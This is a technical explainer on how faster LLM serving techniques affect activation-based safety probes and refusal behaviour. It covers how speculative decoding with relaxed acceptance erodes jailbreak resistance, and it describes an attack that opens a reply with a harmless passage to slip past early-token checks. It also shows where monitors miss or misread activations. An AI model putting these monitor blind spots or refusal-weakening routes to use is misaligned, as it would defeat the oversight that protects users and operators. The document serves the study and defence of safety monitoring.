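# How Faster Inference Affects Safety Monitoring and Refusal in Language Models

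## How a language model is served and what a safety monitor reads

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then the surrounding software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process. Each repetition uses billions of stored numbers, called weights, on graphics processors (GPUs) that are expensive to buy and power. Companies that offer models to the public therefore put a lot of engineering into producing the same or nearly the same text with less computation.

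Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and that behaviour is stored in the weights. Some companies also run small detectors on a model's activations, the vectors it computes internally while processing a token, because these can reveal a harmful request before the model starts its reply. Techniques that make inference (running a trained model) more efficient can prevent detectors from reading the activations. They can also change the activations or the weights, so the detectors and refusals may no longer behave as they did in testing.

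### One request through a serving engine

A serving engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, is software that runs one model for many users at once. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* follows a request through the vLLM code of August 2025. The engine turns the prompt into tokens and puts the request in a queue. When the request's turn comes, the GPU runs the model over all the prompt tokens in a single pass, or in a few passes if the engine cuts a long prompt into chunks. This phase is called prefill, and it ends with the first token of the reply. The model generates the rest of the reply in a phase called decode, where each pass processes only the newest token. For a 1,000-token prompt with a 300-token reply, prefill processes the 1,000 prompt tokens and decode takes 299 further passes.

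The two phases have different bottlenecks. In prefill, the GPU loads the weights once and uses them to process 1,000 tokens, so the speed of arithmetic is the limit. In decode, it loads the same weights to compute just one token, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for memory. Much of the engineering in serving engines aims to reduce this waiting time or make use of it.

Decode needs to process only the newest token at each step because the engine stores what the model computed for the earlier ones. In every layer, the model computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value. The key determines how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and the value is what they take from it. Neither changes as the text grows, so the engine stores both in the KV cache. The cache is large. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, it takes 128 kilobytes per token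 at 16 bits per number, or about 170 megabytes for the request above. vLLM is built on *PagedAttention*, a method that keeps the cache in small blocks (16 tokens each by default), which can be anywhere in memory and shared by several requests. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) reports that this let vLLM serve two to four times as much text per second as the best systems of the time.

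Loading the model's weights takes as long for one token as for a hundred, so the engine runs many users' requests together as a batch. According to Gordic, vLLM joins all the sequences end to end into one long "super sequence" and uses masks so that each token draws only on its own conversation. A single step might include one new token from each of forty users and part of a forty-first user's prompt, and the mix changes at every step as requests finish and others join.

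Batching is the first complication for anyone who wants to look inside the model. The table that passes through each layer has one row per token but doesn't record which request each row belongs to. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a software library for reading activations in live serving, has to use the engine's scheduling records to match rows to requests at each step.

### Layers, the residual stream and probes

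A token enters the model as a vector, 4,096 numbers long in the case of Llama-3.1-8B, and passes through the layers in order. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network, the MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After layer L it is

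x_L = x_0 + o_1 + o_2 + … + o_L,

where x_0 is the vector that stands for the token at the start and o_1 to o_L are the outputs of the layers so far. All communication between layers goes through this sum, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. That makes the residual stream the natural place to look, and Khatri calls it the standard site for probing.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each number in one activation vector by a weight of its own, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold:

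score = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_d·x_d + b; raise an alarm if score > τ.

A developer finds the weights w and the constant b by running the model on prompts with known labels, such as harmful and harmless, saving the activations and fitting the classifier to them. This doesn't change the model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which is hard because legitimate security work produces very similar prompts. Their linear probe scores every token of the prompt and averages the scores. Averaging can hide a short harmful passage in a long document, so they also built probes that use the highest-scoring token.

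Linear probes are attractive because they read activations the model already computes and add little computation of their own. A probe on one vector of Llama-3.1-8B needs 4,096 multiplications, and the model needs roughly two million times as many to process the token. The usual alternative is a second language model that reads the conversation and judges it. Kramár and colleagues note that this could double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first.

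Khatri's demonstration shows that a probe can flag a prompt before the model replies. The probe read the residual stream of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, at the last token of the prompt. It was trained on 1,400 online comments, half of them toxic, and on 300 others it reached an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85, depending on the layer. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) In a live run with a threshold of 0.5, the probe scored a friendly remark about a recipe at 0.025 and an insult at 0.991. It flagged the insult during prefill, and generation stopped after one token, a line break. Two prompts on a small model are little evidence of accuracy, and Khatri does not present the probe as a usable toxicity detector.

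A second language model that reads only the prompt could also raise an alarm before the reply begins. But the probe needs no second model, and it can keep scoring every token of the reply with almost no extra arithmetic.

In research code, reading an activation is easy. The researcher attaches a hook, a few lines of code that run when the computation reaches a chosen point and copy out the vector there. Reading an activation is much harder in a serving engine because of how the engine saves time.

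### Refusal

A model trained only to continue text will continue a request for a bomb recipe much as it continues any other text. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, either by rewarding refusals or by giving it examples of them.

Researchers obtain a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on prompts that it should refuse. Adding this vector to the residual stream makes the model refuse more, even when requests are harmless, and removing the activations' component along it makes the model refuse less.

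The method comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who described refusal as controlled by a single direction. But in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of prompts, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and found that they differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). Pushing the model along any of them still raised refusals in much the same way. A result by Zhao and colleagues, reviewed in *Minionese* (2026), matters more for monitoring. They found that a model can represent that a request is harmful separately from whether it will refuse, and that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal but not the representation of harm. A probe may therefore still work in a model that has stopped refusing, and evidence about refusal doesn't necessarily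 apply to probes, or vice versa.

### Five ways to make inference cheaper

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. Ordinarily each kernel writes its result to the GPU's main memory and the next one reads it back, which takes time. A fused kernel performs several operations and keeps the intermediate results in a small, fast memory on the chip. The best-known example, from *FlashAttention* (2022), never writes the table of how strongly each token draws on each other token to main memory, which made the attention computation 7.6 times faster. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) starts from the fourth version of FlashAttention.

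Speculative decoding is designed to reduce the waiting time in decode. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them in one pass. If the batch is not too big, this pass takes little longer than producing a single token. The engine keeps the proposals before the first one that fails the check. The target's weights stay the same, but its passes now include tokens that never reach the user.

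Many requests begin with identical text, such as the standing instructions a company puts before every conversation. With prefix caching, the engine reuses the keys and values it computed for that text in an earlier request and runs prefill only on the rest. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* says the technique has almost no downside and does not change outputs, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also use it. Prefix caching does change what the engine computes for a given request, because the cached tokens do not go through the model again.

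Quantization means storing numbers with fewer bits. Eight billion weights take 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so decode spends less time waiting for data to load. vLLM lists 4-bit and 8-bit formats among its standard speed features. Developers can quantize the weights, the KV cache or both, which rounds each quantized number to the nearest value the smaller format can hold.

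In distillation, a developer trains a smaller student model on the outputs of a larger teacher and then serves the student. This can save more computation than any of the other techniques because the model itself is smaller. But the student has its own weights and activations, so a probe trained on the teacher may not work on it. If the student's activation vectors have fewer entries than the teacher's, the probe has too many weights to be applied at all.

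### Hidden and altered activations

A speed-up can affect a monitor in two ways, which call for different remedies. The first is by hiding activations. The model does the same computation as before, or reuses an earlier result, but the monitor cannot read the activations. They may exist only briefly on the chip, the engine may not compute them for this request, or they may be in memory but the hook that would read them never runs. The last case arises with CUDA graphs, which are recordings of a sequence of GPU operations that the engine replays without running the Python code again. Hooks are part of the Python code, so they don't run during a replay, and Khatri's library works with vLLM only when the operator turns the graphs off.

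A speed-up may also alter activations rather than hide them. The monitor still receives a vector of the right shape and computes a score from it, but the numbers differ from those its developer trained it on, or come from a different model altogether. Systems engineers can fix hidden activations by changing the engine to copy them out, but if activations are altered, someone has to test the probe again on the new numbers and perhaps retrain it. Altering activations can also affect refusal, but hiding them does not, because a model can refuse without anyone reading its activations.

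Quantization and distillation change the activations that a safety monitor reads. Prefix caching and fused kernels mostly hide activations from the monitor. Speculative decoding produces extra activations for rejected tokens, and the monitor must discard these activations.

The line between hiding a model's internal values and altering them is not perfectly clean, because trying to read a hidden value can slightly change the model's output. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with hooks placed throughout Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, as it ran on vLLM. Reading the residual stream left the output identical to the last bit. The attention table could not be read, because FlashAttention never stores it. Hooks on the queries and keys (a query is the vector that a token matches against the keys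 of others) worked, but they changed the output slightly. A hook at that point prevents the software from fusing the operations on either side of it, so the value between them is stored in memory at 16 bits instead of staying at 32. The difference disappeared when the whole model ran at 32 bits.

### Why the order of addition matters

Small changes of this sort come from rounding. Most models run in bfloat16, a format that uses 16 bits for each number and keeps eight significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 256, but only the even ones between 256 and 512, so the computer must round 257. Because 257 is halfway between 256 and 258, a tie-breaking rule rounds it to 256.

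The sum of 256, 1 and 1 depends on the order of addition. From left to right, 256 + 1 gives 257, which rounds to 256, and adding the other 1 gives 256 again. If the two 1s are added first, they give 2, and 256 + 2 gives 258, which the format can hold. GPUs usually keep running totals at 32 bits and round to 16 only at the end, so real discrepancies are much smaller, but order can still change the result in any format with a fixed number of digits.

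A model adds up thousands of products for every number it computes, and the order of addition depends on factors unrelated to the prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to batching. When a batch is large, each GPU core can compute whole sums by itself. When a batch is small, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts. This changes the order of addition, which can change the result. Thinking Machines multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and got different results for that row. Repeating either calculation gave the same result every time. The numbers behind a user's reply therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

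Small numerical differences usually don't visibly change a model's output. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the texts diverge from there. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. In one example, the model's first choice was "know" in one run and "have" in another, where the two tokens had probabilities of 46.64% and 46.65%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model that reasons at length before it answers, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. At 32 bits, accuracy did not vary. For the two models without long reasoning, the standard deviation stayed below 2 points on the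 same problems even in bfloat16. This fits the explanation, since a swapped token can affect more later steps in a long chain of reasoning.

A probe that reads only the prompt is less affected than you might expect from these figures. The prompt's tokens are fixed, so only the rounding error itself changes the activations the probe reads. During generation, rounding error can also change which token the model picks, and the probe may then be reading activations for a different sentence.

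### The economic question

A probe needs very little arithmetic, but using one can slow inference if the operator has to switch off CUDA graphs or prefix caching to read the activations. On a large service, losing even a few percent of speed costs real money. Keeping numerical results stable also slows inference. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the kernels Thinking Machines wrote to give the same result at any batch size slow matrix multiplication by about 20%. Elhage and colleagues remarked in 2021 that the form of a computation that people can understand best is probably different from the form that runs fastest. They were discussing ways to write down a model's mathematics, but the same concern applies to serving engines. It is still unclear how much speed a company must give up to keep its model monitorable and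 its refusals intact, and whether fast inference always requires that loss or only engines whose designers had no reason to provide access to activations do.

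## Which speed-ups are proved to leave outputs unchanged

Some techniques for faster inference are proved to leave the model's output unchanged. Where the proof applies, the model should refuse harmful requests as often as before, and the operator has less to retest. What has been proved varies greatly from one technique to another.

| Technique | What stays the same | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
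| Fused attention | The function the model computes | Rounding |
| Prefix caching | The function the model computes, if the engine finds the right cache entry | Rounding |
| Speculative decoding, strict acceptance | The probability of every possible reply, up to rounding | Which of those replies a particular run produces |
| Speculative decoding, relaxed acceptance | The target's weights, but not its output probabilities | Replies shift towards those of the draft model |
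| Quantization | Nothing is guaranteed | The weights or cached values, and so the probabilities |
| Distillation | Nothing is guaranteed | The whole model |

### The same function with different rounding

Attention takes a weighted average of the value vectors of earlier tokens. If those tokens have scores s_1, s_2, … and values v_1, v_2, …, the result is

(e^s_1·v_1 + e^s_2·v_2 + …) / (e^s_1 + e^s_2 + …).

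A fused attention kernel processes tokens in chunks, keeping running totals for the numerator and denominator of the softmax-weighted average, and divides at the end. It rescales both totals to keep the exponentials from overflowing, but this scaling cancels in the division. The kernel otherwise changes only the order of the additions, so in exact arithmetic its result would be identical to that of standard attention.

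Prefix caching is exact because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two requests that begin with the same text therefore need the same keys and values for that text, and the engine only has to check that the text is the same. vLLM does this by computing a hash, a short fingerprint, for every full block of tokens. Each hash includes the previous block's hash, so a match on one block implies a match on everything before it. The hash also covers any images in the prompt and any add-on weights in use. Versions before 0.11 could in principle give two different prefixes the same hash, in which case a request would have continued from someone else's text. The default hash is now SHA-256, which makes this practically impossible, though operators can still choose a faster, weaker one.

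Rounding can still differ in both cases, for example if the engine computed the cached keys in a batch of a different size. This can occasionally change which of two nearly tied tokens the engine selects.

No comparable proof exists for quantization or distillation, so developers have no guarantee in advance that the resulting model will still refuse what the original refused. They can measure how much the behaviour has changed afterwards.

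### The acceptance rule in speculative decoding

Proving that speculative decoding leaves outputs unchanged is harder, because a small draft model proposes most of the text. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) at Google showed how to use the draft model without changing the large model's output distribution in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind independently developed the same method in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*.

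Let p(x) be the probability that the target model gives to x as the next token, and q(x) the probability that the draft model gives it. The draft picks a token x at random according to q. The engine then does the following:

1. It accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
2. If it rejects x, it draws a replacement from the distribution p′(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σ max(0, p − q), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

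The engine always keeps a drafted token that is at least as probable under the target model as under the draft model. If the token is less probable under the target model, the engine sometimes rejects it and picks a replacement from the tokens that are more probable under the target model than under the draft model.

Suppose the first token of the reply to a harmful request decides whether the reply is a refusal. The target model would refuse with probability 0.7 and comply with probability 0.3, while the draft model would refuse with probability 0.2 and comply with probability 0.8.

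- The draft proposes refusal 20% of the time. Since 0.7/0.2 is more than 1, the engine always accepts. This contributes 0.2 to refusal.
- The draft proposes compliance 80% of the time. The engine accepts with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, which contributes 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3 to compliance.
- In the remaining 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 of cases, the engine rejects compliance and draws a replacement. The differences p − q are 0.5 for refusal and −0.5 for compliance, so the replacement is always refusal. This contributes another 0.5.

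Refusal ends up at 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, the target's own rate.

The same bookkeeping works for any p and q. The chance that the draft proposes x and the engine accepts it is q(x)·min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). Adding this up over all tokens gives the overall acceptance rate β, so the engine rejects with probability 1 − β. The positive differences max(0, p − q) also add up to 1 − β, because p and q each sum to 1. The chance of a rejection followed by the choice of x is therefore (1 − β) × max(0, p(x) − q(x))/(1 − β), or p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). Together the two routes give

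min(p(x), q(x)) + p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)) = p(x).

With several draft tokens, the engine applies the rule from left to right and discards every draft token after the first rejection, because those tokens were proposed to follow the rejected one. If it accepts them all, it samples one more token directly from the target model. Each token therefore has the same probability as the target model would give it after the same text, which means each complete reply also has the same probability as it would under the target model alone.

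The proof does not depend on the quality of the draft model. Leviathan and colleagues point out that even a draft model that picks tokens at random would leave the output distribution unchanged. A bad or malicious draft model can only slow the system down, provided the engine implements the rule correctly.

The guarantee, though, is only that outputs match those of the target model as the engine runs it. If the operator has quantized the target, speculative decoding reproduces the quantized model's behavior, including any damage to its refusals. A high acceptance rate does not rule out such damage. In an experiment where the target's KV cache was quantized, acceptance rates did not indicate a problem.

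Chen and colleagues add the qualification "within hardware numerics", because checking several tokens in one pass changes the rounding. They tested the effect on quality using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with a 4-billion-parameter draft model. Chinchilla solved 45.1% of programming problems without speculation and 47.0% with it, at 2.46 times the speed. Its news summaries scored 0.112 without speculation and 0.114 with it. Both comparisons used random sampling, and neither measured refusals.

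### Looser acceptance rules

Strict acceptance wastes computation. In the example, the engine rejects half of the draft model's proposals, even though the target model would have complied 30% of the time. Many developers have therefore loosened the rule to gain speed.

A rule that accepts any draft token to which the target gives a probability of at least 0.25 can make refusal less likely. If the target gives refusal a probability of 0.7 and compliance 0.3, both qualify, so the engine accepts whatever the draft model proposes, and the probability of refusal falls from 0.7 to the draft model's 0.2. The target still runs at every step with all its safety training in place, but the engine uses its probabilities only to reject tokens below the threshold.

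*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) proves the general result. When the engine accepts every token in some allowed set, the output follows the draft's distribution restricted to that set:

P(x) = q(x) / Σ q over the allowed tokens.

Some acceptance rules use the target's probabilities only to decide which tokens are allowed, then let the draft choose among them. Typical acceptance, introduced with the Medusa system, works this way, with a threshold that can fall when the target is uncertain. So does SpecCascade, which allows every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. The harm comes from letting the draft choose, because refusal would stay at 0.7 if an engine applied the same 0.25 cut-off to the target's own sampling.

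Other rules stay closer to the target. A "lenient" rule accepts with probability min(1, p(x)/(ℓ·q(x))), where ℓ is between 0 and 1. With ℓ = 0.5, no token can become more than twice as likely as it is under the target, so compliance rises to 0.6 and refusal falls to 0.4. A rule designed to sample from an even mixture of the two models gives a refusal rate of 0.45. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds to the acceptance test a tolerance that depends on how uncertain the target is. This is reasonable when several continuations are equally good, but the tolerance also applies when the target gives refusal and compliance similar probabilities.

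*Revisiting Lossy Verification* measured how rules like these affect accuracy. Compared with the target under the same cut-off, SpecCascade lowered accuracy by 0.38 percentage points on easy mathematics problems and by 6.67 points on hard competition problems. Testing only on easy benchmarks can evidently miss most of the damage. Typical acceptance did worse when combined with EAGLE-3, a system that drafts a tree of alternative continuations. On another set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 76.1% for the target with a matching cut-off. The researchers did not test safety behaviour.

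Whether a service uses strict acceptance depends on its settings. The documentation of vLLM's *rejection sampler* states that the code strictly follows Leviathan and colleagues. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* lists three acceptance settings: strict (the default), probabilistic and synthetic. The synthetic setting aims for an acceptance rate that the operator chooses, so the proof doesn't cover it. Modular's serving engine offers typical acceptance as an option, along with a relaxed rule for reasoning tokens.

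### A test of refusals at temperature zero

The proof covers an algorithm, but the serving engine that implements it may contain mistakes. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) tested in June 2026 whether a draft's behaviour affects the output of the serving engine vLLM 0.19. Temperature controls how randomly the engine picks tokens. At zero, it always picks the target's most probable token, as if that token had a probability of 1. Strict acceptance then keeps a draft token only if it is the target's top choice, so the text should be the same with and without speculation.

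The core of the study is 16,783 samples from three pairs of small models, one from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. The target models have 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The 953 prompts include 100 plainly harmful requests, 120 jailbreak prompts, questions that test for bias and truthfulness, and multiple-choice questions that test general ability.

Under strict acceptance, 2,592 of 2,859 outputs (90.66%) were byte-for-byte identical to the target's own. Kadadekar attributes the differences in the other 267 to rounding. For ten of them (0.35% of all comparisons), an automatic safety classifier put the two versions in different categories, for example a refusal and an answer. Refusal rates on the harmful requests were 79%, 97% and 98% for the three targets, both with and without speculation.

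For the most demanding test, Kadadekar made a corrupted draft by training the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on human preference data with the labels swapped, so that it learned to favour the harmful answer. By itself, this model refused 2% of harmful requests, against 93% for the original. When it drafted for the unmodified 3-billion-parameter target, the outputs were identical to those with the normal draft on all 4,006 samples. A draft quantized to 4 bits also made no difference. This agreement is closer than the theory requires, since rounding could have changed a few outputs. It probably didn't because the checking pass has the same shape whichever draft is used, so the additions happen in the same order.

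Kadadekar summarises the differences in refusal with Cohen's h, an effect size for two proportions (the difference between 2·arcsin√p_1 and 2·arcsin√p_2), for which 0.2 conventionally counts as small. The largest value for refusal of harmful requests, 0.024, came from switching the number format from fp16 to bfloat16, which keeps fewer significant digits, and not from speculation. Refusals fell from 79% to 78% in that run, and roughly half of the outputs changed. On the jailbreak prompts, the effect of the switch reached 0.054. Changing the number format therefore had a larger effect than the choice of draft, though both effects were tiny.

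This is good evidence that vLLM implements the rule correctly at temperature zero. It has several limits:

- Kadadekar did not test sampling at higher temperatures, where he thinks leakage would be most likely.
- He did not test EAGLE or Medusa.
- For each pair of models, the study could reliably detect only changes of 7.4 to 8.3 percentage points, or about 4.3 points after pooling several runs. The small number of changed outputs shows that little happened on these prompts, but other prompts might behave differently.
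- He ran a 70-billion-parameter target with speculation and measured 83.9% refusal, but never ran it without speculation, so there is nothing to compare the figure with.

The study's second arm, which Kadadekar describes as typical acceptance, also found no effect. But he ran it with vLLM's "probabilistic" setting, and vLLM lists no typical-acceptance option, so the arm may not have tested a relaxed rule. This is harder to notice at temperature zero, because if the engine sets the top token's probability to 1 before it applies a threshold, no other token can pass, and a relaxed rule behaves just like the strict one.

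### Tests of relaxed acceptance

Some relaxed rules do accept other tokens at temperature zero, because they use the target's original probabilities or accept a mismatch with a fixed probability. In October 2026, *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) tested six relaxed rules, each over a range of settings, on 200 jailbreak prompts, 200 prompt injections (hidden instructions that try to divert a model from its task), and ordinary mathematics and programming problems. The paper reports each result as a share of the gap between the draft's score and the target's. The averages below are converted back into percentages.

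| Test | Target model | Target alone | Strict acceptance | Relaxed acceptance | Draft alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks resisted | Qwen3-8B | 90% | 91% | 74% | 20% |
| Jailbreaks resisted | Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 84% | 66% | 11% |
| Injections resisted | Qwen3-8B | 82% | 75% | 58% | 3% |
| Injections resisted | Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 82% | 64% | 6% |
| Mathematics solved | Qwen3-8B | 93% | 93% | 90% | 50% |
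| Mathematics solved | Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 81% | 79% | 41% |

Compared with strict acceptance, relaxed acceptance lowers mathematics scores by 2 or 3 points and resistance to jailbreaks by 17 or 18 points. An operator who checked only the mathematics score would conclude that the change did little harm. As the rules become more permissive, resistance to attacks often starts to fall when the engine accepts around 30% of draft tokens, while for several of the rules the ordinary scores don't fall until about 70%.

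At temperature zero, the strict column should match the target alone, but in two rows it is about 7 points lower. On 200 prompts, that is about 15 changed results, a far higher rate than Kadadekar's ten in 2,859. The cause could be rounding, inconsistent verdicts from the language model that judged the replies, or a flaw in the code. This is the only measurement that casts doubt on the claim that strict acceptance is harmless in practice, and it needs to be replicated.

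Zhang and colleagues explain the gap between safety and mathematics by where the errors fall. They prove that a relaxed rule can change the average score on a task by at most

TV_1·I_1 + TV_2·I_2 + TV_3·I_3 + …

Here TV_t measures how far the rule shifts the probabilities of the token at position t, and I_t is the most that a single token at that position can change the expected score. In the example of the 0.25 threshold, the first token shifts by 0.5 and alone determines the outcome, so refusal can fall by at most 0.5, and it falls by that full amount. The measured shifts were largest at the start of the reply. Safety outcomes are also mostly settled there, since a reply that opens with a refusal usually remains one. A mathematics solution can go wrong at any point, so its sensitivity is spread more evenly.

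This suggests using the strict rule for the first few tokens and the relaxed rule after that. Strict checking of the first token alone restored Qwen's resistance to jailbreaks to the target's level, while Llama needed strict checking of the first four. The average speed hardly changed in either case. An attacker could still have the model begin with a harmless passage before the harmful part. Zhang and colleagues tried this with injections that first make the model repeat the question. With strict checking of the first 12 tokens, Qwen resisted 60.5% of them, compared with 41.5% with the relaxed rule throughout and 62.5% for the target alone.

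Most of these experiments ran at temperature zero. The repair improved resistance to jailbreaks by about as much at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0, which indicates that relaxed rules weaken refusals under sampling too. Zhang and colleagues report only the size of the improvement at these higher temperatures. The case for strict acceptance under sampling still rests on the proof and on quality benchmarks like those of Chen and colleagues.

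A draft model can also make the output safer. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) used a small draft model with extra safety training and an acceptance rule that blends its predictions with the target's. This made the large model much harder to jailbreak. From their results, Kadadekar calculated effect sizes of up to 1.30, more than fifty times his own largest figure for refusals. When an engine doesn't use strict acceptance, the draft model's safety training affects the safety of the whole system.

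### What a monitor reads when the engine rejects a draft

All these guarantees cover only outputs, not whether anyone can read the activations behind them. Fused attention and prefix caching give the right result but make some activations unavailable to a monitor. Speculative decoding gives the monitor too many activations.

Suppose the draft answers a harmful request with five tokens, "Sure, here is how". The target model processes them in one pass, together with the last token of the conversation so far, so every layer computes six vectors. The engine then compares the probabilities, rejects "Sure", and draws "I" instead, which begins the reply "I can't help with that". Five of the six vectors are real activations of the target model, but they represent the discarded draft text. The token "I" has no activations until the target processes it in the next pass.

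A probe that scores every vector it is given would therefore also score rejected tokens, which never appear in the reply. If it raises an alarm based on the highest-scoring token, a rejected token may cause it to flag a reply in which the model refused. If it averages over tokens, the rejected ones distort the average. The engine can report which tokens were accepted only after the last layer has finished, but a probe usually reads an earlier layer. The monitor has to hold its scores until it receives that report, then drop those of the rejected tokens.

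The number of discarded vectors can be large. Leviathan and colleagues show that if the engine accepts each draft token with probability α, and the draft proposes γ tokens at a time, one pass of the target produces on average

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. With α = 0.8 and γ = 5, this is 3.69 tokens from six positions, so the monitor should ignore 38% of the vectors. With α = 0.5 it should ignore 67%. The share is probably highest in the very conversations that a monitor is there to catch. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen, strict speculative decoding made mathematics answers 81% faster but replies to jailbreak prompts only 5% faster, presumably because the draft kept proposing to comply and the target kept refusing.

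Wang and colleagues track how often the engine accepts the draft model's tokens, in groups of seven, and treat a low acceptance rate as a sign of a jailbreak. On their test prompts, the rate was clearly lower for harmful requests than for mathematics questions, especially at the start of the reply. Measuring it takes almost no extra computation because the engine already counts acceptances. But the method depends on the draft and target models reacting differently to harmful requests, which Wang and colleagues arranged by giving the draft model extra safety training. An ordinary draft model that complies whenever the target does would not produce this signal.

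Some draft models need the target model's activations to work. Those in the EAGLE family use the target's hidden states, according to Modular, so an engine that supports them already has a way to pass activations from one model to another.

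## Measurements of how serving engines expose or hide activations

An appendix to *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) contains a short program that reads an activation from Llama-3.1-8B while the model runs on vLLM. The program attaches a hook to layer 16, as in ordinary research code, and turns off CUDA graphs so that the hook works. The layer returns two tables, and the hook saves the last row of the first one to a file as a vector.

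All three choices cause problems on a busy server. Without CUDA graphs, vLLM may run at a third to half of its normal speed. The first table doesn't contain the residual stream. The last row belongs to the right request only if the engine is serving one user at a time. The engine also never stores the attention pattern (how strongly each token draws on each earlier one), which some monitors need.

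### Attention patterns that never reach memory

A token's attention weight is e^s, where s is the token's score, divided by the sum of e^s over all tokens. A fused kernel finishes computing that sum only after the last chunk, when it has already discarded the individual scores. In *OrigaMI*, a system for running monitors inside vLLM, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) point out that the kernel never holds the final weights, even on the chip. A hook therefore cannot copy them.

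The fused kernel is designed to avoid storing the attention weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and every head computes its own attention weights. For a single prompt of 16,000 tokens, storing them all at 16 bits would take about 260 gigabytes, more than three times the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU.

A monitor rarely needs all the attention weights, though. Blum and colleagues wrote a modified kernel, FlashInspect, that exports only the weights above a threshold τ. It relies on the running sum of e^s, which can only grow, so a token's share of it can only shrink. Suppose τ is 0.15 and the first chunk contains two tokens with e^s equal to 4 and 1. Their shares so far are 0.8 and 0.2, so the kernel keeps both. The next chunk adds a token with e^s equal to 5, which brings the sum to 10 and the three shares to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. A second, smaller kernel then computes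 the final shares and drops the token at 0.1. The first kernel never drops a token whose final share is above τ, and since the weights in a row add up to 1, at most 1/τ tokens per row can end above it.

On Llama-3.1-8B with 16,000-token prompts, FlashInspect added 4.9% to the time between output tokens. Computing the weights a second time added 22.7%.

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method. Its plug-in for vLLM, developed at IBM, saves the queries and keys of a few chosen heads and recomputes the attention weights from them afterwards. One of its applications, Attention Tracker, checks for prompt injections by measuring how much attention certain heads give to the original instruction. The example configuration for an 8-billion-parameter IBM model lists 41 heads and saves only the last token's query, so the plug-in recomputes only one row of each head's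 table.

Fused attention is a minor obstacle for current safety monitoring. Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 methods that read or edit a model's internals and grouped them under ten representative methods. Only one of the ten needs attention weights. Most of the others use the vector that leaves the MLP at the end of a layer, and it is easy to make a mistake there.

### A layer output that is not the residual stream

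The model normalises the residual stream, rescaling the vector to a standard size, before attention or the MLP uses it. In research code, a layer adds its MLP output m to the running total r and returns r + m, which the next layer normalises. vLLM does the addition and normalisation in one fused kernel, so it has to postpone the addition. For models of the Llama family, a layer returns the pair (m, r), and the next layer adds them.

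A hook that takes the first element therefore gets m, the MLP's output, instead of the residual stream. Khatri warns of this error, and the appendix quoted above contains it. The error is easy to miss because the two vectors have the same length, so a probe run on m still returns a score. The operator might conclude that the probe doesn't work on vLLM, or might not notice a problem at all.

Adding the two vectors corrects the error. *VERS* (2026), which edits activations inside vLLM to steer a reasoning model, also works on the sum. Khatri's library Undercurrent, released by the company Wrynx, makes a separate copy of the sum because the next fused kernel overwrites both originals. Before each release, a test runs the same tiny models in vLLM and in Hugging Face Transformers, the standard research library. The captured vectors must agree within one part in a thousand. Reading m by mistake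 produces an error about as large as the vector.

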